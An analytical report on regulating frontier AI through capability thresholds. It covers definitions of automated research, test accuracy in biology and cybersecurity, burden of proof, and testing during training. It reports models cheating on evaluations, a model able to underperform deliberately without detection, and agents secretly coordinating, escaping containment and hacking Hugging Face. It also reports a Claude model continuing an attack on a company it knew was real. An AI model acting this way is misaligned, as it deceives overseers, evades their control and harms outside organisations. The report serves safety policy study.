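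Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from her colleagues' findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The policy's wording leaves room to disagree. The measured ratio is 1.9, slightly less than the doubling the policy describes, and METR's baseline may not be the fastest earlier period, as the policy requires. If AI caused only 80 percent of the acceleration, it alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. But the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic observes *or expects*, and AI only has to be a substantial cause of it. McCandlish promised in early November that the company would soon report where it stood relative to the threshold.

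Whether a ceiling would stop Anthropic depends on the burden of proof. Anthropic could continue under a rule that stopped only developers that had shown a doubling, since the confidence interval starts at 1.5. It would already have had to stop if the rule required developers to rule out a doubling.

### One laboratory under every definition

A laboratory where models write 80 percent of the code could still progress only 1.3 times as fast as before. If writing code used to take 30 percent of a project's time, and models now do 80 percent of that work almost instantly, they save 24 percent of the total. The project then takes 76 percent as long, so the laboratory works about 1.3 times as fast. People still choose the experiments, wait for the results and interpret them.

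| Definition | What it describes | Has the laboratory crossed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Models write most of the code | Task | Yes |
| OpenAI, High | Added worker | Probably |
| OpenAI, Critical: superhuman research scientist | Replaced worker | No |
| OpenAI, Critical: a generation in a fifth of the time | Speed of progress | No |
| Anthropic: all research staff replaceable | Replaced worker | No |
| Anthropic: progress doubled | Speed of progress | No |
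| Google DeepMind: automation | Replaced worker | No, unless one team that mostly writes code is enough |
| Google DeepMind: acceleration | Speed of progress | Depends on whether 30 percent is "substantial" |

The laboratory's work is the same in every row, but a regulator using the first definition would already have stopped it, while one using Anthropic's would let it continue. By the measure in Anthropic's example, the laboratory gains about 17-fold in a year, up from 9-fold before but short of the 81-fold threshold.

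The figure of 1.3 is also a poor guide to what may come next. Suppose a new model takes over choosing experiments and interpreting results, which together account for another 40 percent of the original time. A project would then take 36 percent of its original time, and progress would jump from 1.3 to 2.8 times the original rate. With one new ability, the laboratory would far exceed the doubling in Anthropic's test. The laboratory's index would show this only after it had built and scored several more models.

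### Where a regulator could draw the line

A speed threshold is also awkward to enforce because it measures a company's progress rather than a model's ability. If a laboratory's progress doubles in a year when it used four models, the regulator has to decide which of them to restrict. The same model might double progress at a company with plenty of chips and barely help one with few, so it would be above the ceiling at one company but not the other. Replacement thresholds share some of this weakness. Under Anthropic's cost condition, a model could cross the threshold just by becoming cheaper to run.

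A task threshold at least applies to the model itself, and testers can check it before the company puts the model to work. Code-writing would be a poor choice, since a ceiling there would stop products that millions of programmers use safely. An open-ended research project, like the ones Kirgis and colleagues set, would be closer to the danger. The ceiling could be set where independent experts accept a model's results about as often as those of human researchers. Anthropic's policy suggests that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds might be sensible, although it would attach only milder safeguards to them.

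The speed of progress would still be a useful check on such a test. If a company's models kept failing the test while the pace of its research doubled, the regulator would know that the test was missing something. But the test would be slow and expensive, because each trial needs an unpublished question and experts who can judge the answer, and a few trials would leave a wide margin of error.

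## How accurately dangerous abilities can be tested

Capability thresholds are supposed to track danger more closely than compute does, but regulators have to infer an ability from a test score, which can mislead even when the threshold is sensible. Evaluators have much more experience with tests in biology and computer security than with tests of open-ended AI research, so those two fields give a better idea of how accurate a capability threshold can be.

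### From a threat to a score

A developer sets a threshold by choosing a threat, such as an amateur making a dangerous virus, and describing the ability that would make the threat serious. OpenAI's High threshold in biology, for example, describes the ability to help novices create known biological threats. Nobody can responsibly test that directly, so the developer chooses a proxy task, which is safer but should require similar skills. Testers then grade the model's attempts and compare the score with a cut-off.

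OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, lists four sets of laboratory questions for the High level. OpenAI calls the cut-offs, which it took from human experts' scores, "indicative". Because models refuse some questions, OpenAI also calculates the score with every refusal counted as correct.

| Test | Cut-off | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
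|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting in virology | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra scores above the cut-off on two tests and below it on one. On the test of hands-on knowledge, the result depends on how OpenAI treats refusals. Some of the cut-offs are also unreliable. The one for unpublished protocols is the 80th percentile of 12 scientists' scores, so two or three people largely determine it.

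The score can stop reflecting the threat at any step. An attacker needs materials, money and patience as well as knowledge, so a model can cross a threshold without causing any harm. A threshold can also miss a danger that builds up gradually. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn developers against comparing a new model only with models already on the market, because each one might seem to add little risk while the total kept growing.

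The proxy task may also be too different from the threat it is meant to measure. To check for the higher Critical level in biology, OpenAI asks models to predict, among other things, how small changes to a well-studied human protein affect what it does. Astra scored 0.40, where 1 is perfect, which is below the cut-off of 0.60. OpenAI based the cut-off on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admits it was difficult to set. A model could do badly on this task and still be dangerous in some other way.

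The grading also has problems. OpenAI retired another protein test partly because unfinished versions of a model had inferred hidden information from the name of a setting in the test software. ExploitBench tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. In one task, Astra failed with the flaw it was given but succeeded with a different one it recalled.

### A laboratory trial with novices

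By mid-2025 the best models outscored experts on several biology tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such models also helped beginners in the laboratory. Most of the team works at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Of these, 76 were randomly assigned to a group that could use the internet with all AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally stop hazardous answers. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had safety training but no instruction in laboratory methods, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless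 ones.

The five tasks imitated the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. The main outcome was success in all three central tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus). Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The people who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

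This difference could easily be due to chance, and other results favoured the AI group. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have modestly reduced the chance of success, more than doubled it, or had an effect anywhere in between.

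The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8 percent of participants would succeed without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers suggest several reasons why good test scores did not lead to laboratory success. Experts write the questions in most benchmarks and can spot a bad answer, but novices may not be able to. For example, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Participants may also have needed more skill in using the models, though those who used them most did no better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

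The trial is good evidence that question scores overstated how much mid-2025 models helped beginners, but much weaker evidence about the danger. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project, all of which would make a real attempt harder, but a terrorist group might recruit people with some training. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results to estimate the worst case. OpenAI and Anthropic also released improved models while the trial was still running, and apparently nobody has published a similar trial with models from 2026.

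### A simulated attack on a company network

Proxy tasks in computer security can be much closer to the threat, because a practice attack and a real one both take place on computers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones" to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, according to The Decoder. The model starts without passwords and has to reach a protected database. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps form nine milestones, so testers can also measure partial progress.

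| AISI report | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Late April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos completed 22 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16. By May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos had also completed an attack on a second simulated network, which no earlier model had done.

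Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. Three successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, so the table does not show whether GPT-5.5 was better or worse than the first version of Mythos. The change from no successes to six within weeks is harder to explain by chance.

AISI concludes that Mythos can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone has given it access. Many organisations have networks like that, so the result relates fairly directly to harm. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) says that by August the ability was no longer confined to a few closed models.

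A regulator can learn much less from the simulation about well-defended targets, because the network had no defenders and little security software, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) describes tests on more realistic networks, including some with active defences on the machines. The best systems exploited real flaws and moved through internal networks, but their results varied greatly between runs, they struggled with long attacks, and they left signs that could alert defenders. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also noted that attacks by current models tended to be fairly easy to detect.

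### Three time horizons for one model

METR's time horizon is a more general measure of how much a model can do on its own. METR gives a model more than 100 software tasks that take people from a few minutes to about a day, and calculates how the chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

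METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave GPT-5.6 a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate above 270 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes as nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Discarding the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work.

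All three ways of scoring cheating have a flaw. Counting it as failure can make the model look too weak, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success can make the model look too strong, because finding a loophole in a test is a different skill from doing the work. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR does not consider any of the three resulting numbers a robust measurement.

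METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. That may well be right, but it is a judgement about what the model could probably do. METR based it on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's lawyers also had to approve METR's post. METR says they changed none of its conclusions, but it tells readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

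The same method had worked for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR measured a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350, and could use this to support its view that the model was a low-risk improvement on its predecessor. Even a precise time horizon is only indirect evidence of danger, because it measures success at self-contained software tasks.

### How quickly models outgrow the tests

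METR was also running out of difficult tasks, and AISI has the same problem. Besides the simulated networks, AISI uses a set of shorter security tasks. Only six of these would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time.

AISI's time-horizon tests allow 2.5 million tokens per task, compared with up to 100 million in the network simulation. AISI keeps this limit because without it, success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. The limit makes results comparable across years, but it also makes them understate what an attacker with a larger token budget could do.

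OpenAI has retired the two automated tests it used for the High level in cybersecurity, because recent models had reached the top of the scale. Astra then scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, even on the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. It also solved 99.2 percent of the problems in SRE-Bench when given four attempts at each. OpenAI had introduced SRE-Bench in that same report, so the test had almost no room to measure further improvement even when it was new.

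AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of security tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If a tester wrote tasks eight times as long as the best model can now handle, models would catch up after three doublings, or about 14 months, at that rate. Mythos and GPT-5.5 were ahead of the trend. Longer tasks also take longer to calibrate. Timing one expert on a 100-hour problem takes two and a half working weeks, and a regulator would want several experts.

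A test can still enforce a ceiling after the best models have reached full marks, provided the limit is below the top of the scale, because any model over the limit must be stopped, however far over it is. But if the hardest task requires less ability than would be dangerous, a perfect score shows only a minimum level of ability, and a harmless model may get the same score as a dangerous one.

### Proving an ability and its absence

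A single success can prove that a model has an ability, but repeated failures cannot rule it out. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra the goal of breaking into a widely used web browser but were not allowed to suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and it adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. In a separate trial, it broke through an operating system's protections within 12 hours.

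The outside security firm Irregular got a more mixed result. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. These failures don't disprove the attack that OpenAI's experts saw working, but they leave room to argue about whether Astra meets the threshold, which refers to "many" hardened critical systems.

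The difference between proving an ability and proving its absence is partly arithmetic. If a model succeeds in an attack 10 percent of the time, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is:

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 10 percent of attempts, a tester who makes ten attempts will miss the ability about one time in three. To be 95 percent confident that the success rate is below 1 percent, the tester needs about 300 attempts, all of them failures. Even a 1 percent rate may be dangerous, because an attacker who can try 100 times has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

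Giving a model more attempts at a test corrects only for bad luck, while better prompting or tools can reveal abilities that the testers missed. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. METR found the open misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it. If future models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to hide their misbehaviour.

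### How OpenAI decides when it is unsure

OpenAI has several times treated a model as dangerous before it had proof. In July 2025 it applied its High safeguards for biology to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. In February 2026 it applied its High safeguards for cybersecurity to GPT-5.3-Codex. It called both decisions precautions.

After a few days of internal tests on Astra, OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not "rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A model reaches this level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

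While OpenAI was still unsure whether Astra met the Critical level, it tightened security around the model, paused internal work with it that did not meet the new standard, and arranged for government agencies and safety organisations to test it. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra met the Critical level. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was of limited use, because the model might have learned about the flaws in training. OpenAI had therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that became public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two further flaws that nobody had reported.

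By OpenAI's later assessment, the precaution was justified. It was also a fairly small burden, since the Critical level requires safeguards and OpenAI released the model two days after confirming that level. If the Critical level had been a ceiling, the same doubt on 7 August would have stopped development for at least 25 days, and the confirmation would have extended the stop until OpenAI met the ceiling's conditions. A company facing such a stop would have a strong reason to find the evidence less worrying.

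### Who bears the burden of proof

A rule therefore has to specify what happens while the evidence is unclear. Raman and colleagues describe two standards for studies of how much a model helps an attacker. One requires the developer to show that the average estimate is below the threshold, and the other that the upper end of the confidence interval is below it. A third option, the most lenient, would let the developer continue until someone shows that the whole interval is above the threshold.

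The table applies these standards to the biology trial and to two of METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, using two invented limits. One forbids models that more than double a novice's chance of success on a laboratory task, and the other forbids time horizons above 24 hours.

| Standard | Biology trial: 1.4 times (0.74 to 2.62) | Cheating counted as failure: 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | Cheating discarded: 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
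|---|---|---|---|
| Stop only if the whole interval is above the limit | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| Stop if the best estimate is above the limit | Continue | Continue | Stop |
| Stop unless the whole interval is below the limit | Stop | Stop | Stop |

In these examples, the developer always has to stop under the strictest standard and never has to under the most lenient one, whatever the data. When tests are this imprecise, the choice of standard matters more than exactly where the limit is set.

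The lenient standard lets through more of the models that are dangerous. It also rewards poor testing, because a small study has a wide interval and can rarely prove that a model is dangerous. The strict standard stops more harmless models, but it gives developers a reason to pay for better studies. When an interval overlaps the threshold, Raman and colleagues would collect a larger sample. If the central biology estimate stayed the same, researchers would need at least three times as many participants, or close to 500, to bring the upper end of its interval below 2. They might need more, since some of the uncertainty comes from differences between tasks.

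There is a good case for putting the burden on developers, who have the model, the money and most of the information. Raman and colleagues generally prefer to err on the side of safety. They want wider margins for models with published weights, because nobody can withdraw the weights once they are out. They suggest the threshold for such models could be about halfway to the level of a human expert.

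But no developer can prove that an ability is absent, so a strict rule has to define how much evidence is enough. It could specify the number of attempts, the computing budget for each and the highest success rate that the results may fail to rule out. The rule would still stop every model too capable for the available tests to measure, including harmless ones. It would have delayed GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cheating made the measurement unreliable, although METR had other reasons to think the model was below the danger level. A regulator could accept such reasons, as METR did, but would then be relying on expert judgement instead of the measurement the ceiling was supposed to use.

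## Why testing after training can be too late, and what can be done about it

Even a perfectly accurate test can only measure the abilities of a model that has already been trained. If the model scores above the ceiling, the developer has already built what the ceiling was meant to prevent. A thief could copy the model, staff could misuse it, and it may have done harm before the test ended. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during testing.

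### The attack on Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first warning sign to 12 May, when an agent (a copy of a model working on a task by itself) left a note for other agents in a system for installing software. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and offline, but they began to use the system as a message board, and on 26 May one reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who dealt with the next problem did not know how much the agents were communicating.

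That problem came on 4 July, when the agents' heavy traffic made the software system fail. OpenAI's staff rebuilt it, which accidentally erased the message board, and resumed testing hacking ability. By 8 July, agents running one of the research models, which OpenAI calls Internal Model 1, had set up a new board and were back on the internet. Many were stuck on problems that no OpenAI model had solved, so they looked for the answers elsewhere. On 11 July they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and they later obtained some private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

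OpenAI did not investigate until an alert on 19 July, eight days after the break-in. Hugging Face had already announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and disclosed it the next day.

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, reports in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. They had found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. The account of the earlier warning signs therefore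 comes from OpenAI itself.

### Three breaches during Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest breaches dated from April, and Anthropic found them on 23 and 24 July. The two organisations it had managed to contact by the end of the month had not noticed anything.

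The tests were hacking exercises against fictional companies. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the security firm that supplied the exercises. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target and gained access to several hundred rows of its data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems before the host site removed it. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

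Anthropic considers this more an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is reasonable for most of the runs, since the models were acting on false information from Anthropic. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four runs that the company was real and carried on. But the cause makes little difference to the timing of a rule, because the harm came before anyone had a test result to act on.

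### How far the incidents support the objection

Harm can come before release. OpenAI never planned to release Internal Model 1, and Anthropic had not released its research model. (Anthropic does not say whether the runs with Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 took place before those models came out.) A rule that took effect at release would have missed at least the two unreleased models. Some legal duties have this gap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with Californian and European law, applies its risk assessments to released models, and to internal models only when they might get around human oversight.

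The incidents do not show that any of these models was above a ceiling. Developers had not agreed on one, and a plausible ceiling might have allowed all of the models. Internal Model 1 was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was OpenAI's first model at its Critical level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI flagged it as possibly Critical on 7 August, about four weeks after the attack. Anthropic's models used only basic methods.

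If models like these can do harm during a test, models above a ceiling could do much more. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, no better aligned than OpenAI's, could take over the entire internet. He presents this as a personal concern rather than a measured forecast, and the timescale is very uncertain.

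Better containment would remove part of the problem. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that running the model with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could make it over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. But OpenAI had improved its monitors with hindsight, and testers often remove safeguards to see what a model can do without them.

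Containment failed again after OpenAI had strengthened it. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September a model still in training gained limited internet access, and that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has since built a system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. But somebody still has to notice the problem and give the order, which took more than a week in July.

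### Tests on partly trained models

A developer can find out sooner whether a model is nearing the ceiling by testing saved copies during training. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that developers' policies typically provide for tests during training as well as before and after deployment, and set conditions for halting. If a copy saved halfway through training is already close to the ceiling, the developer can stop training before the model is finished.

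Unfinished models follow instructions poorly, so testers would have to give each copy some post-training to find out what it can do. This takes time, and it may not reveal everything that full post-training would add.

OpenAI's investigation suggests that warnings can appear early. When its researchers re-examined a training run that had contributed to Internal Model 1, they found that agents had increasingly probed the systems around them and communicated without permission as training went on. This is evidence about the model's behaviour rather than its ability, but the researchers could have found it before the July tests.

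Testing a partly trained model can be dangerous too. The first message board appeared during training, so testers need secure systems from the beginning. Some tests are also too slow. Unless the developer paused training, the results of an eight-week biology trial would describe a version of the model that was already eight weeks out of date.

Tests during training cannot replace later ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks, which a limited number of staff used internally. The staff saw failures that existing tests had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access while it wrote new tests and added monitoring.

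### Tests at fixed steps of effective compute

Under the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, Anthropic had to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also had to test every three months, in case fine-tuning or new tools had made a model more capable.

Suppose the last model tested took 10^25 FLOP to train and the next will take 10^27 with the same methods. Under the fourfold rule, tests are due at 4 × 10^25, 1.6 × 10^26 and 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and again at the end. If the run lasts 100 days at a steady pace, these tests fall on days 4, 16, 64 and 100. The developer gets the first test results after using only about 4% of the planned compute.

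Unlike a calendar schedule, the rule also adapts to the speed of progress. If effective compute grows 9-fold a year, as in the example Anthropic later used for its research threshold, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months. If progress is twice as fast, it takes less than four months.

The weakness is that somebody has to estimate effective compute, and estimates of algorithmic efficiency vary enormously. Reasoning training makes this worse, because the small amount of extra compute behind o1's gains would hardly count towards a fourfold increase unless the developer also recognised the new method as a large gain in efficiency. The three-month rule was a useful backstop for such cases.

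Anthropic extended the backstop to six months in October 2024 but kept the fourfold step. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy, replacing this schedule with periodic risk reports, such as those from February and August, alongside the safety reports it publishes with new models. This gives Anthropic more room for judgement, but outsiders can no longer compare two numbers to check whether it tested on time.

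### Safety cases before training continues

A regulator could instead require the developer to justify a training run before it starts. Companies in aviation and nuclear power use safety cases for this kind of justification. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to developing AI systems, including training them, as well as to deploying them.

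On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI capability adds complexity that makes aviation's rigour hard to match.

The documents would cover how the developer trains the model to behave well, contains it and monitors it. 卜 describes the review process in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. After the training team makes its case, another employee writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws, and the team must answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any of whom can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, training stops automatically. A new problem that undermines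 the safety case, such as a security flaw, triggers a plan to pause every affected run.

This process might have helped in July. To resume the hacking tests, staff would have had to explain why the software system had failed, and a colleague looking for flaws might have asked what the agents had been writing there. However, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside or outside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, goes further and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to public release.

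None of this sets a ceiling, since a developer can train a model of any ability if it can argue that its safeguards are sufficient. A regulator could make a safety case part of a ceiling by requiring the developer to show that a training run will not produce a model above the limit. The people with a veto are also executives of the company that wants to train the model. Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's would help, because they would assess how companies train models as well as the finished products. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that OpenAI's plan would be enough, but thinks that carrying it out fully would be a great improvement.

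To show in advance that a run will stay below a ceiling, a developer needs a forecast. It could measure a dangerous ability in several small models, work out how the ability grows with compute, and extend the trend to the planned run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI took a related step in August, holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller ones to study the models' behaviour and check its safeguards. Forecasts of general ability can be quite good, as the predicted scores of GPT-4.5 showed. But if none of the small models has the dangerous ability, there is no trend to extend. A forecast is therefore a better reason to start tests early than to skip them.

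### How large the safety margin has to be

A model's abilities can grow between one test and the next, so the developer has to stop at a level below the ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is a time horizon of 100 hours. Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that the length of task models can complete was doubling roughly every four months. If the developer tests every three months, the growth between tests is:

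2^(3/4) ≈ 1.68

A model that scores 59 hours today could reach almost 100 hours by the next test. The developer therefore has to stop at about 60 percent of the ceiling, even if its tests are perfectly accurate.

Real tests can also underestimate a model. In one of METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, the top of the range was about 3.5 times the central figure. The developer has to allow for that as well:

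stopping level = ceiling / (growth between tests × possible underestimate)

100 / (1.68 × 3.5) ≈ 17 hours

The stopping level falls to about 17 percent of the ceiling. The table gives the result for other intervals, again with ability doubling every four months.

| Time between tests | Growth between tests | Stopping level if the test is exact | Stopping level if the true value may be 3.5 times higher |
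|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous testing | None | 100% | 29% |
| 1 month | 1.19 times | 84% | 24% |
| 3 months | 1.68 times | 59% | 17% |
| 6 months | 2.83 times | 35% | 10% |

Improving the tests would help more than running them more often. Halving the possible underestimate while still testing every three months would raise the stopping level from 17 to 34 percent. Testing continuously with the same poor test would raise it only to 29 percent.

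If the test was accurate, a developer that leaves a wide margin and stops at 17 hours gives up about ten months of progress that the ceiling would have allowed. Critics of capability thresholds could fairly say that such a rule would mostly stop harmless models.

The margin may also need to be wider than the one in the table. If a test takes a month and training continues in the meantime, the developer has to allow for four months of growth instead of three, and the stopping level falls from 17 to 14 percent. If automated research doubled the speed of progress, three months would bring as much growth as six months do now, and the level would fall to 10 percent.

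All these figures assume that ability grows smoothly. If a new training method tripled a model's time horizon between two tests, from 59 hours to 177, the model would be far above the ceiling. A regulator can widen the margin to allow for a jump, but has to guess how large the jump might be. Growth within a single training run may also be much faster than the four-month figure, which compares successive leading models. The arithmetic works only for abilities measured on a scale such as hours, because 60 percent of "able to replace a research scientist" has no clear meaning.

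### Deleting or locking away a finished model

One objection to such wide margins is that a model stored on a disk harms nobody. The developer could finish training, test the model in a secure place, and delete it or lock it away if it is above the ceiling. This would avoid halting the training of harmless models because of a forecast or an early test.

OpenAI has already withheld models in this way. After the July attack it quarantined the weights of Internal Model 1, and in September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been less honest than its predecessor about its actions and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. But thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hoped to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning. A company could therefore withhold one model and reuse most of its training to build a stronger one. A regulator enforcing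 a ceiling would have to forbid further training of the stored model as well as its release.

The developer would then have to protect the weights for as long as the ceiling lasted. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. OpenAI's agents moved through its internal networks from 13 to 19 July before an alert exposed them. OpenAI's summary of the incident mentions no theft of weights, but the company took six days to notice its own agents and might also fail to notice an intrusion by a foreign intelligence service.

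Deleting the weights removes the risk of later theft only if no copies remain, and an inspector would find that very hard to prove. The developer would still have the data and the code, and would know that they work, so it could train the model again. It would also have a strong reason to dispute the test result, because the deleted model may have cost a great deal of money.

Locking a model away works best against dangers that require many users, such as helping novices make a virus, because the novices never get access. It works less well when the danger is automated AI research, since the developer is the user and may have benefited from the model before finishing the tests. It also cannot undo an attack the model carried out during testing.

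## Prediction error during training as a measure between the two

A regulator who tests finished models may act too late, and one who caps compute in advance has to keep guessing how much ability that compute will produce. Prediction error partly avoids both problems because engineers can measure it throughout pre-training, and it falls when methods improve as well as when compute grows. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki proposed common limits based mainly on this measure.

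### How log-perplexity works

A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Log-perplexity measures how much probability it gave to the tokens that actually came:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

N is the number of tokens in the test, and each p is the probability the model gave the correct token at that point. If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 90, 50 and 10 percent, the negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 1.03. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100 percent would score 0. Perplexity is the exponential of log-perplexity, here about 2.8, so this model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

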